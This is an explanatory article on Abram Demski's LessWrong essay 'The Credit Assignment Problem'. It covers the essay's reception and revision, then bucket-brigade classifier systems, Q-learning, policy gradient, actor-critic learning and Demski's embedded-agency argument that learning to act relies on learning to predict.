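# Abram Demski's "The Credit Assignment Problem" (2019) and embedded agency

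## The 2019 essay and the problem it names

Credit assignment is the problem of using feedback about results to improve the strategy that produced them. For example, a chess program that loses a game has to work out which moves to play differently next time. Abram Demski posted *The Credit Assignment Problem* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, on 8 November 2019. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory behind safe AI. He argued that nobody has convincingly solved this problem for an agent that learns while it acts in the world, and that the closest attempts rely on a separate ability to predict.

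The essay is the fifth post in Demski's October 2019 sequence *Partial Agency*. Partial agency is his term for optimizing through some channels of influence while ignoring others. One example of a partial agent is a system that predicts the news as accurately as it can but never tries to make the news more predictable. Demski labels the essay "slightly crazy" at the top, and about two thirds of the way through he warns that the rest is intuitive and conjectural. The definition of the problem and its history come well before that warning and rest on fairly ordinary computer science.

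### Revision and reception

LessWrong's moderators later curated the essay, selecting it for the forum's wider readership. The moderator who wrote the curation notice found credit assignment a useful abstraction, but worried that the essay's many high-level concepts would make people "bounce off", including those with a strong background in AI alignment.

A year after publication, the essay went through the forum's annual review, in which users decide which old posts have lasted. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* scheduled nominations for early December and written reviews until 11 January, followed by a vote. *The 2019 Review votes are in!* gives the results for 116 posts. Among voters with at least 1000 karma (the forum's reputation points), Demski's essay tied with one other post for 52nd place. His "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", from the same sequence, came third, and his "Selection vs Control"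 tied for 11th.

The essay's middling rank was enough to get it into the *Modularity* volume of the resulting book set, *The Engines of Cognition*. In *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, the computer scientist William Gasarch (2022) rated the essay "Meh". He liked the opening examples and some of the ideas, but thought it then went off topic and ran too long.

Demski mostly agreed with the diagnosis but disagreed about which part of the essay was its topic. During the review he wrote that his main point had been the gradient gap, his name for the difference between prediction, where feedback shows how to improve, and action, where it does not. He had written the introductory material quickly to get to that point, and suspected that people had nominated the essay for the introduction. He said that if the essay reached the book, he would rewrite it significantly and discuss more of the actual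 algorithms.

Demski revised *The Credit Assignment Problem* at some point. The present text refers to "the original version of this post" and has a section on policy gradients that responds to a commenter, and one comment quotes sentences that are no longer in the essay. The text also mentions InfraBayes, a framework whose name dates from 2020. In the winter of 2020–21 Demski spoke of a rewrite as still to come, so he most likely made the main revision in 2021, when the book was in preparation, though nothing on the page confirms this.

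### What counts as credit assignment

Demski defines the credit assignment problem in terms of a learner engaged in some task. The learner uses a strategy made up of interacting pieces, such as a set of rules, a set of people or a neural network. It receives feedback about how well it is doing, such as money or a reward signal, and aims to use that feedback to adjust the strategy.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was already using the term in 1961 for the problem a game-playing program faces when it gets a single win or loss and has to divide the credit among the many decisions that led there. Lee Robinson's glossary entry *Credit Assignment* gives a present-day example in which an AI agent works for an hour, taking hundreds of steps through files and searches, and the result disappoints. One score for the whole hour gives almost no information about which step to change.

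Demski applies the idea much more broadly than either. He says that voters assign credit when they judge politicians on their record, and so do courts when they apportion fault. He calls evolution a "relatively dumb" credit assignment algorithm, and he also counts Bayesian updating, which shifts belief toward the hypotheses that predicted the evidence best. A definition this broad covers practically all learning, so it can't by itself show that anything is unsolved. But it makes it possible to compare very different methods by how each gets from the third part of the definition to the fourth.

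That step involves two difficulties, which Demski distinguished in a reply to a commenter. A learner needs some notion of better and worse, and it needs a way to divide the credit among the pieces. The early history he tells is mostly about the second.

### Classifier systems and the bucket brigade

In the 1970s John Holland began work on learning classifier systems. He had recently invented genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding and mutating candidate solutions, and wanted to apply the same adaptive idea to thinking. A classifier system is a population of small if-then rules. Some respond to the outside world, some to messages from other rules, and some act. Holland combined evolution with an economy in which rules pay each other for services, and rules with more money take part more often. He hoped that a complicated ecology of rules would develop and solve hard problems.

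Credit assignment then depends on how payments are distributed. In the bucket-brigade algorithm, an early proposal, the system pays the rule that produced a good output, that rule pays the rule that activated it, and so on back along the chain.

An invented example shows the flow. Rule A reads the situation and wakes rule B. B wakes rule C, and C takes an action that earns 20 coins. Every rule starts with 100 coins and, each time it fires, pays a tenth of its holdings to whatever woke it. (The outside world woke A, so A's payment leaves the system.)

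| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| After run 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| In the long run | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Only C gains on the first run. B gains on the second, because C now has more coins and pays B a tenth of them. A gains on the third, without any part of the system having to identify A's contribution. The holdings eventually settle at 200 coins per rule, with each rule taking in 20 coins per run and paying out 20.

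Now add a parasite, P. The outside world triggers P on every run, and P posts the same message as B. C would have fired without P, but both rules now count as having activated it, so C splits its payment between them. In the long run C still holds 200 coins and pays out 20 per run, 10 each to B and P. P settles at 100 coins. B falls to 100, and so does A, because B can now pay it only 10 per run. The system earns the same as before, but A and B each earn half as much, even though P contributes nothing. With nine parasites, A and B would fall to 20 coins each. Because wealth governs which rules get to take part, worse rules could then displace them and break the chain.

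Demski argues that letting C decide whom to pay wouldn't fix the problem, because the rules are supposed to be "itty bitty fragments" of a thought process and deciding who deserves credit is a very complex task. To refuse P its share, C would have to know what would have happened without P, which such a small rule could not work out. The designers therefore fell back on a fixed payment scheme, which could be exploited.

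The difficulty split the field into two approaches. Holland's original approach became the Michigan style, and Kenneth De Jong and Stephen Smith (Demski's text has "Stephanie") founded what became the Pittsburgh style. A Michigan system gives credit to individual rules, while a Pittsburgh system evolves entire rule sets and selects among them by overall performance. Demski compares Michigan to a firm that promotes good employees and fires bad ones, and Pittsburgh to consumers who choose between whole firms.

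In the example above, a Pittsburgh system would give the set the same score with or without P. P could stay in the set, but it couldn't grow by taking from B, because the system has no internal payments. However, someone has to run each complete set and add up its results before learning anything, so the Pittsburgh camp gave up Holland's aim of a system that learns as it goes.

### Backpropagation, Q-learning and the end of the dispute

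Demski thinks two later inventions made the argument between the camps obsolete. The first is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Early learning rules worked only for networks with a single layer, as Anil Ananthaswamy recounts in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams established the method for deeper ones. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the network's output was as a single number. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, to compute $\partial L / \partial w$ for each weight $w$. This is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, so it shows how to adjust that weight to reduce the loss.

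Demski calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was trying to do. Both pass credit back along chains, but backpropagation bases credit on each part's effect on the loss. If small changes to a part don't affect the loss, its gradient is zero, wherever it sits in the chain. P would therefore get no credit just for being next to a useful rule.

The second invention is Q-learning, which handles rewards that arrive late. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When it acts, receives reward $r$ and lands in a new state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

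$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the learner changes its estimates, and $\gamma$ sets how much it discounts later rewards. The bracket compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one made a step later. Suppose a decisive action comes at time 12 and its payoff at time 32. The estimate just before the payoff rises first, then the one before that, and with enough repetitions the credit reaches step 12. This resembles the bucket brigade, except that the quantity moving backwards is a prediction of reward.

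On Demski's reading, the two camps had conflated two questions: whether to credit the pieces or the whole, and whether to learn from a running stream of experience or from complete trials. Michigan paired pieces with the stream and Pittsburgh paired wholes with trials, but neither pairing is necessary. "Obsolete" is a fair description of the dispute but a little harsh as a description of the field, since classifier systems survived by incorporating the lesson. Stewart Wilson's XCS, from 1995, for example, is a Michigan-style system with an update rule modelled on Q-learning.

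Demski notes that Q-learning does assume the learner can observe the full state of its environment. If the situation at time 13 looks the same whatever the learner did at time 12, then the estimates for time 13 are also the same, and credit cannot pass back to the action that earned it.

### Learning with and without a second try

In offline learning, a fixed function scores whole candidate strategies. The learner can hold one strategy fixed, total its reward over everything, then do the same for another and compare. Demski calls this solving the problem "with a sledgehammer". Backpropagation, as he describes it, belongs here because it is an efficient way to improve a score that is assumed to exist already.

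In online learning, actions and rewards form one continuous stream that can't be reset. A learner that acts at time 12 and receives a reward at time 32 has taken nineteen other actions in between. It never finds out what would have happened had it acted differently at time 12, and it has no function it could use to evaluate an alternative strategy.

Demski connects this to the distinction in "Selection vs Control" between selection processes, which can score the candidates they choose among, and control processes, which cannot. An engineer who tests fifty thermostat designs in a laboratory and keeps the best is doing selection. A thermostat on the wall is doing control, because it can't rerun the evening to check how warm the room would be if the heating had come on an hour earlier. Q-learning and related methods matter to Demski because they provide a substitute for the missing score, and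 most of the essay is about what each substitute has to assume.

### The embedded agency agenda

The research programme that Demski had been building at MIRI with Scott Garrabrant opens with the same contrast between having a function and not having one. Their post "Embedded Agents" ranked first among the AI posts in *2018 review voting results*, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the programme at length. It describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, can hold all of it in his head, and treats it as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. Emmy "doesn't have a function. She just has an environment", which she lives inside and is trying to change.

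The theory of agents like Alexei is in decent shape. Its best-known model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs all computable models of its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. For agents like Emmy there is no comparable theory. Demski and Garrabrant name four complications and use them to divide the subject into four subproblems, with the warning that all of these are heavily entangled:

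- An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. Decision theory, in their sense, is the problem of what it means to choose the best action when the choice is just another fact about the environment.
- It is smaller than its environment. Embedded world-models is the problem of making good models that fit inside such an agent, given that the true world is too large to be one of its hypotheses.
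- It can reason about itself and improve itself. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals.
- It consists of parts similar to the rest of the environment. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping those parts from working against the whole or against each other.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* belongs to the embedded agency agenda through its author and the questions it takes up, though it never uses the phrase "embedded agency". The parasites in Holland's economy are a small, concrete failure of subsystem alignment. Demski also avoids Bayesian methods for much of the essay because he doesn't want to assume a "grain of truth", which roughly means that the learner's hypotheses include the real environment. An agent smaller than its world can't count on that. His later worries about myopia and tiling concern whether an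 agent would choose to keep its own design, which is a matter of robust delegation.

But the fit is not perfect, because AIXI also learns from a single stream with no resets, even though it sits entirely outside its world. The online problem would therefore remain for an agent with none of Emmy's complications. An agent in Emmy's position has to solve it with less memory and a model of the world that is certainly wrong somewhere.

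## Learning from reward without a model

One way to match rewards to actions is to use a model. Demski's example is a company with disappointing profits. The managers can't work out what to change from the profit figure alone, but they know a lot about what drives it. They can see whether sales fell or costs rose, trace poor sales to a fault in the product, and the fault to one part of the production line. They may also decide that the whole economy is in a slump and they should change nothing.

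Every model brings assumptions. Q-learning needs a fully visible state, AIXI needs only a computable environment, and some newer frameworks assume even less. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards, has a large family of "model-free" methods, which don't learn to predict the environment. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that these methods still depend on assumptions about which rewards belong to which actions, so they are not free of modelling assumptions.

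### Simulators and episodes

Many model-free methods train in a simulator. The algorithm runs a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions) many times, estimates how good it is, and adjusts it. Demski calls this "100% cheating" for his purposes, because the simulator is a very good model of the environment that a programmer has built for the learner.

Most of these methods also divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and assume that the rewards in each episode depend only on actions taken within it. The method can then credit every action in the game with the final result, without working out which moves mattered. An animal can't divide up its life like this, because what it did last week may affect whether it eats today. Demski adds that even a whole lifetime isn't an episode for evolution. An animal that helps raise its grandchildren may have fewer offspring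 of its own, but the ones it has do better.

Demski calls the episode boundary a "model", which is a loose use of the word. In reinforcement learning, a model normally predicts what the environment will do next, and a rule about where games start and stop doesn't do that. But his complaint holds whatever the rule is called, because someone has to know that the moves in game 6 didn't affect the result of game 7, and the learner didn't discover this itself. He grants that most practical tasks divide into episodes reasonably well, and that simulators allow far more practice than the real world would.

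### AIXI and its model-free counterpart

Demski's standard of comparison is AIXI, which needs neither episodes nor a simulator because it uses its models of the environment to work out which actions led to which rewards. AIXI is not computable, and it has limits even as an ideal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent can meet a strong standard of long-run success, which is roughly that the agent eventually acts as well as possible in every computable environment. A weaker standard requires this only on average over time. For some ways of discounting future rewards, an agent can meet the weaker standard, but that agent is not computable either.

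Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, tried to do for model-free learning what AIXI does for model-based learning. They assume the best policy is a computer program and search programs directly. In each round, their algorithm, ODPS, takes the first n programs from a list of all programs, gives each a fixed amount of computing time, and runs each for a number of episodes. It then uses the program with the best average reward for a much longer stretch. All of these quantities grow without limit from round to round. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the average reward converges to the best that any computable policy could achieve.

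Demski calls the algorithm "incredibly dumb" next to AIXI, and the paper's experiment suggests why. The agent had to find its way out of a 48-cell grid. It saw only one bit at each step, and its moves had the opposite of their normal effect 30% of the time. To keep the search manageable, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber replaced the list of all programs with a list of simple tables that map recent observations to actions. The best policy was number 128 on the list and depended only on the last three observations. It entered the search in round 13, but ODPS didn't pick it out reliably until about round 20. By their formulas, round 20 alone tested 200 policies for about 61 episodes each.

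Demski wrongly describes ODPS as cutting experience into longer and longer episodes, which gradually have less to do with each other. In the paper, the episodes are part of the task, and every policy reaches an end state after a time with limited average and variance. The number of episodes per policy grows, but not their length. His main objection still holds, because ODPS depends on the environment reliably giving each policy a fresh start. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber themselves equate their condition with ergodicity, the assumption that an environment keeps returning to the same situations, so that early mistakes eventually stop mattering.

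### A learner that undoes its changes

Demski thinks an older proposal, Schmidhuber's *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1995), makes more progress. It starts from the principle that "life is one-way", meaning that the environment can't be reset and no experience repeats exactly. The learner chooses actions according to a set of probabilities, and some of its actions change those probabilities. A fixed supervisor then selects which changes to keep.

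Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$. If the learner begins its first batch of changes at time $s$, the supervisor keeps the batch for as long as

$$\frac{R(t)-R(s)}{t-s} > \frac{R(t)}{t}$$

The average reward since the first surviving batch of changes has to exceed the average over the learner's whole life. For each later batch, the average reward since the batch has to exceed the average since the start of the previous surviving batch. If the latest batch fails, the supervisor restores the old probabilities and checks the batch before it. The learner chooses when a batch ends and the test begins, so it can learn how long to wait for a reward.

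Demski compares this to a person who responds to a bad period in life by forgetting everything since it began. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the supervisor restores the probabilities but leaves the learner's working memory unchanged. The method requires only that good policies yield reward reliably enough to pass their own test, so it works without episodes or an ergodic environment.

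His counterexample takes any environment and subtracts the elapsed time $t$ from the reward at each step. The subtraction is the same whatever the learner does, so the best policy doesn't change, but recent rewards nearly always look worse than old ones. Suppose the learner gets a reward of 5 per step before the subtraction, and at step 100 makes a change that raises this to 15. At step 200, its average since the change is about $15 - 150 = -135$, while its lifetime average is about $10 - 100 = -90$, so the supervisor rejects the change. In general, a first change that adds $g$ per step can pass the test only while $t < 2g$, so no improvement of a fixed size lasts.

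Demski says AIXI would have no problem here. It could learn that rewards fall steadily whatever it does, and allow for that when it compares actions. Schmidhuber's supervisor can only compare rewards before and after a change, so it attributes the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime to that change. Schmidhuber acknowledged this weakness in general terms, writing that the system never has proof that a particular change was the true reason for a higher reward.

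### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods are the hardest case for Demski's argument. They shift a policy toward the actions taken, in proportion to the reward that followed. The simplest is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a policy with adjustable parameter $\theta$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$ and receives reward $r$. REINFORCE then changes $\theta$ by

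$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(a)}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the derivative gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline $b$ is a number to compare the reward with. It can be any number that doesn't depend on the action just taken, including zero.

With $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the average update over all the actions the policy might take is

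$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(a)}{\partial\theta} = \sum_a r(a)\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a)}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)$$

The first step uses the fact that the derivative of $\ln \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The last expression is the rate at which expected reward changes with $\theta$, which is the gradient the learner needs to follow. So the updates are correct on average, even though the learner never observes the reward that any other action would have produced.

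A baseline doesn't affect this average. It contributes $-b \sum_a \partial\pi_\theta(a)/\partial\theta$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The learner therefore doesn't need to know whether a reward of 100 is good or bad. Demski illustrates this with a company that has earned 100K in a quarter and can't tell whether its CEO deserves a bonus. It can pay the CEO a fraction of each quarter's earnings. Some bonuses will reward bad decisions, but better decisions will earn larger ones, and the errors should eventually cancel out.

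"Eventually" can be a long time, as a small example shows. Action A pays 101 and action B pays 100. The policy has a single parameter, a logit $\theta$, and chooses A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it chooses each action half the time. For this policy the derivative in the update is $1-p$ after A and $-p$ after B, so with $\alpha = 1$ the updates are:

| Action | Reward | Update with no baseline | Update with baseline 100.5 |
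|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | +50.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 100 | −50 | +0.25 |
| Average | 100.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, each update pushes the learner strongly toward whichever action it just took. The useful signal is the average, 0.25, but the typical deviation from it is 50.25, which is 201 times as large. Averaging $n$ samples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes $201^2$ samples, or about 40,000. With a baseline of 100.5, a single sample gives the average exactly.

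But the number 100.5 is itself a prediction of the average reward. Williams suggests using a running average of past rewards, and reports that a baseline of this sort can greatly speed up learning. Actor-critic methods go further and learn a prediction for each situation. So learning is possible here without prediction, but it can be extremely slow.

Williams acknowledges that his theorem concerns the average direction of a step and doesn't guarantee that the learner ends up performing well. In one simple case with two actions, the learner always settles on a single action, and there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one. He also says that he "tacitly" assumes the environment's statistics don't change over time. For delayed rewards, he gives a version that works in episodes and credits every step with the final result. He found it especially slow, which didn't surprise him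 because it spreads credit evenly over all past steps.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Demski suggested that learning to act takes two levels, one that learns to predict and another that learns to act on the predictions. In the comments on the essay, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that REINFORCE was surely one-level learning. He said that it works okay and that additions such as critics just let it learn from fewer samples. He also thought that an AI system could copy the way evolution learns, given a good reward function.

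Demski rejected both points. Evolution tests many different genomes in each generation. To do the same, an agent would have to try several actions at each step and get feedback on every one, which is impossible for an agent living through a single stream of events. He also quoted a standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes REINFORCE as well defined only for episodes. It makes no updates until an episode ends, so it would never learn from an episode that doesn't end.

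Shah then proposed a version without episodes. Whenever a reward arrives, the learner takes a policy gradient step for every action so far, giving less weight to older actions. He guessed that nobody could prove anything interesting about this, but expected it to work somewhat. He said he had very weak confidence in all this and didn't know much reinforcement learning theory. Demski agreed that it was possible but still saw a hidden model in the fixed assumption that rewards are mostly due to recent actions.

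Shah answered that he had been objecting to the claim that a one-level algorithm "can never succeed", and that Demski now seemed to be saying only that two levels work better. Demski then changed his mind. An unavoidable punishment will wrongly discourage whatever the agent did just before it, but over time the same actions should also get undeserved rewards, and the errors should average out. He now preferred to read the decaying weights as a preference, a measure of how much the system cares about distant rewards. On that reading, REINFORCE does solve credit assignment without restrictive modelling assumptions. He called REINFORCE "a plausible counterexample", though he added that it might still depend on something like ergodicity.

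In the revised essay, Demski takes back part of this concession. He accepts that policy gradient doesn't need episodes, which he says surprised him, and that it can follow the gradient without knowing which rewards are good news. But he objects that it is noisy, and he suspects that it relies on ergodicity as much as ODPS does. For the errors to average out, the learner has to return to the same situation many times. He says real life may be ergodic, but that convergence would take until the heat death of the universe. He says he is uncertain about this and asks experts to correct him.

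In a later LessWrong discussion about an experiment with the video game Pong, Demski said without qualification that policy gradient doesn't need episodes, because temporal discounting can spread credit over time instead. He also described the noise problem more concretely. If rewards vary a lot for reasons outside the learner's control, policy gradient "superstitiously" strengthens or weakens whatever the learner was doing. A learner with a world model can find out that rewards are unreliable in that situation and give them less weight.

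### Does policy gradient need ergodicity?

Shah's proposal already existed, and so did proofs about it. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, a paper that dates from 2001, analyse an algorithm that learns from one continuing run. It keeps a running trace $z$ of the directions that would have made its past actions more likely. At every step it multiplies the old trace by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and adds the direction for the latest action:

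$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \frac{\partial \ln \pi_\theta(a_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

It then multiplies each reward by the current trace and averages the results. With $\beta = 0.99$, an action from 100 steps ago still has about 37% of its original weight.

Baxter and Bartlett prove that the resulting estimate is close to the true gradient of average reward if $1/(1-\beta)$ exceeds the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting situation matters. According to the companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the systematic error is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by $1-\beta$, and the variance is proportional to $1/(1-\beta)^2$. If the mixing time becomes ten times longer, the learner has to make $1-\beta$ ten times smaller to keep the systematic error the same, and the variance increases a hundredfold. Demski's two complaints,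 noise and ergodicity, are therefore closely connected, because a longer mixing time makes the estimate noisier for the same systematic error.

This work also undermines Demski's idea that the decaying weights are simply a preference for earlier rewards. Baxter and Bartlett point out that on a continuing run, the decayed estimate isn't exactly the gradient of discounted reward either. Changing the policy also changes how often the learner ends up in each situation, and the estimate misses part of that effect.

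The general result behind these methods is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove in two forms. Both have the same formula:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(s,a)}{\partial\theta}\, Q(s,a)$$

Here $\rho$ measures how good the policy is, $d(s)$ is the weight given to state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that state and then following the policy.

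In the average-reward form, $\rho$ is the long-run reward per step and $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in state $s$. Sutton and colleagues assume that this share exists and doesn't depend on where the learner started. This is essentially the assumption Demski suspected. More recent theory for the average-reward case still relies on it. For example, *Order-Optimal Regret with Novel Policy Gradient Approaches in Infinite-Horizon Average Reward MDPs* (2024) uses a lemma for ergodic environments that limits the size of $Q(s,a)$ to six times the mixing time.

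The other form measures the reward from one designated starting state, either with discounting or within an episode. The weight $d(s)$ is then the sum of the discounted probabilities of being in state $s$ at each later time. This form doesn't require the environment to return to earlier situations, so Demski's claim doesn't hold for the theorem as a whole.

It is closer to the truth about learning. Suppose an agent must first walk through one of two doors, each of which locks permanently behind it. The discounted theorem gives a valid gradient for this choice, but the agent gets only one sample of it, and the example with 101 and 100 shows how uninformative one sample can be. To average out the noise, the agent would have to return to the start many times. It can do so if the task is episodic and resets, or if the environment is ergodic and eventually brings it back.

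AIXI couldn't see behind the other door either, but it could use evidence from elsewhere, such as a noise coming through the door, to guess what was there. In practice, policy gradient also needs somewhat less than "the same situation", because a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so lessons from one can carry over to others that resemble it. And for most tasks, the consequences that matter end long before the heat death of the universe. A cook's mistakes at lunch may have tiny effects on the world forever, but they mostly stop affecting the quality of the food within a day or so. Demski's worry applies most to choices with large effects that are slow or impossible to reverse.

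### Current practice

Language model training mostly avoids the problem by making resets easy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, learned by writing a group of answers to the same question. Each complete answer got one score, and the group's average served as the baseline. This is REINFORCE's basic idea with many restarts from one starting point. It also provides feedback on several alternatives at once, which Demski told Shah an agent in the world doesn't have. Resets are usually impossible in tasks such as negotiating with a customer. Even with resets, a single score gives little information about a task with hundreds of steps, so some developers also score the intermediate steps. To do this, they need some way to judge whether an unfinished attempt is going well.

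Clean episodes don't guarantee that credit goes to the right action, as Malenfant and Richards showed in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026). They put two agents in a small grid world with two locked doors and one key. An agent earned 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earned a further 1 if both doors were opened. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key had to drop it for the other. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it, and episodes lasted at most 150 steps. Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, several of them designed for credit assignment among cooperating agents. They ran each method ten times, with 32 parallel copies of the environment and 10,000 episodes per copy.

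All nine methods ended up earning the shared reward less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. One method, a fairly standard policy gradient learner with a critic, did much better than random when its agents were told what action they had just taken. The agents' networks had memory, so this information let them remember, when the reward arrived, that they had dropped the key. The other methods that got the same information still failed.

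The task is harder than a single-agent problem because each agent's partner is also learning. Dropping the key earns a reward only if the partner has learned to use it, so the same action can be worthless early in training and valuable later. This violates Williams's assumption that the environment's statistics stay fixed. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for the partner's influence on the shared reward, and it made the successful learners more consistent.

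## Why learning to act relies on learning to predict

A policy gradient learner can improve without predicting anything, but it learns much faster with a prediction to compare its rewards with. In the conjectural part of *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski offers a general explanation. He uses "update" and "gradient" interchangeably for a direction in which a learner can change, and argues as follows:

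1. To learn, a learner needs a direction of change that is more likely than not an improvement.
2. Learning to predict supplies one for free, because the outcome that the learner observes is the target.
3. Learning to act does not. The learner can't tell which of its actions earned a reward, or what the alternatives would have paid.
4. The direction therefore has to come from a part of the learner that already has one. This part learns to predict future reward, and the policy learns from its predictions.

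The gradient gap is the difference between prediction, where feedback shows which way to adjust, and action, where it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and it rains. She knows that a higher number would have scored better, and can work out the score of any other forecast. A shopkeeper who charges £10 for umbrellas and sells eight doesn't know whether to raise or lower the price, because she never sees how many she would have sold at £9 or £11, and last week's advertisement may explain some of the eight sales.

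For a neural network, the gap appears in the chain rule. Backpropagation finds the effect of a weight $w$ on the loss $L$ by way of the network's output $y$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial w}$$

If $y$ is a prediction, a computer can calculate both factors, because $L$ is a known formula that compares $y$ with the observed outcome. If $y$ is an action and the world responds with a reward $r$, the first factor becomes $\partial r/\partial y$, the rate at which the reward changes with the action. This depends on the environment, so a computer can't calculate it from the network alone. In a later LessWrong discussion, Demski compared learning to predict to a factory whose managers understand and control the whole assembly line, and learning to act to a company whose bad quarter may be due to products it sold two years ago.

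### How a critic assigns credit

Actor-critic methods fill in the missing information with a prediction. The critic learns an estimate $V(s)$ of the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$, and the actor is the policy. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner computes an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If $\delta$ is positive, things now look better than they did a step ago, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. If $\delta$ is negative, the actor becomes less likely to repeat it.

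Take a robot in a hall that is looking for its charger, which is worth 100. It currently goes left or right with equal probability. The left room leads to the charger through a doorway, while the right room leads there only by a long and unreliable route. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an accurate critic, the errors are:

| Move | Reward | Value before | Value after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to left room | 0 | 54 | 90 | 0.9 × 90 − 54 = +27 |
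| Left room to doorway | 0 | 90 | 100 | 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0 |
| Doorway to charger (end) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 + 0 − 100 = 0 |
| Hall to right room | 0 | 54 | 30 | 0.9 × 30 − 54 = −27 |

The robot gets credit for turning left two steps before it reaches the charger. When the reward of 100 arrives, it produces no error, because the critic had already predicted it. Policy gradient without a critic or baseline would strengthen all three moves on the way to the charger, but only after the reward arrived.

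When the critic is accurate, the average of $\delta$ after action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour. A single reward can't provide this comparison with alternatives. The formula follows from the Bellman equations, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states for a very general class of environments.

The critic learns from the same error, by moving $V(s)$ a little in the direction of $\delta$. Its mistakes can mislead the actor. If the critic overestimated the value of the right-hand room at 110, turning right would produce an error of $0.9 \times 110 - 54 = +45$, and the robot would learn to prefer the wrong room until further visits corrected the estimate.

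This also shows that the critic's target is partly an estimate. When the robot leaves the hall, it hasn't yet observed its total future reward, so the critic uses its own next estimate for the rewards still to come. A critic could wait for the real total instead, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, it would have to collect 459 rewards before the remaining ones made up less than 1% of the total weight.

Actor-critic methods count as model-free, but Demski says the critic still has a "model" flavor because it learns to predict, even if it predicts only expected value. One commenter pointed out that in standard, fully observable environments, the optimal value functions are enough to reconstruct all the dynamics. The robot's critic contains much less information, with only one number per location, for one policy and one goal, and nothing about what is in the rooms. But Demski's argument requires only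 a prediction that connects actions to later rewards, and the critic provides one.

### A predictor with a decision rule attached

Demski accepts that predictive learning closes the gap. He says the only issue is that it "doesn't feel elegant", because the learner has to run separate learning procedures for the predictor and the policy. He also raises the obvious reply that anyone who wants to maximize utility under uncertainty needs probabilities anyway.

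Demski's interest in this comes from decision theory. AIXI starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each possible environment. Experience changes these weights, and so AIXI's predictions, but its rule for choosing actions stays the same.

Decision theories built on logical induction have the same design. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. It revises these probabilities over time so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them at limited risk. The decision theory uses the probabilities to estimate each action's utility, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

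Demski suspects that this design explains why theorists can prove so little about the policies such agents learn. The policies are optimal according to the predictor's beliefs, but this is nearly trivial, since the agent used those beliefs to choose them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in this sense. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though others may do better in particular environments. AIXI's predictor has a more informative guarantee, which is that it makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments.

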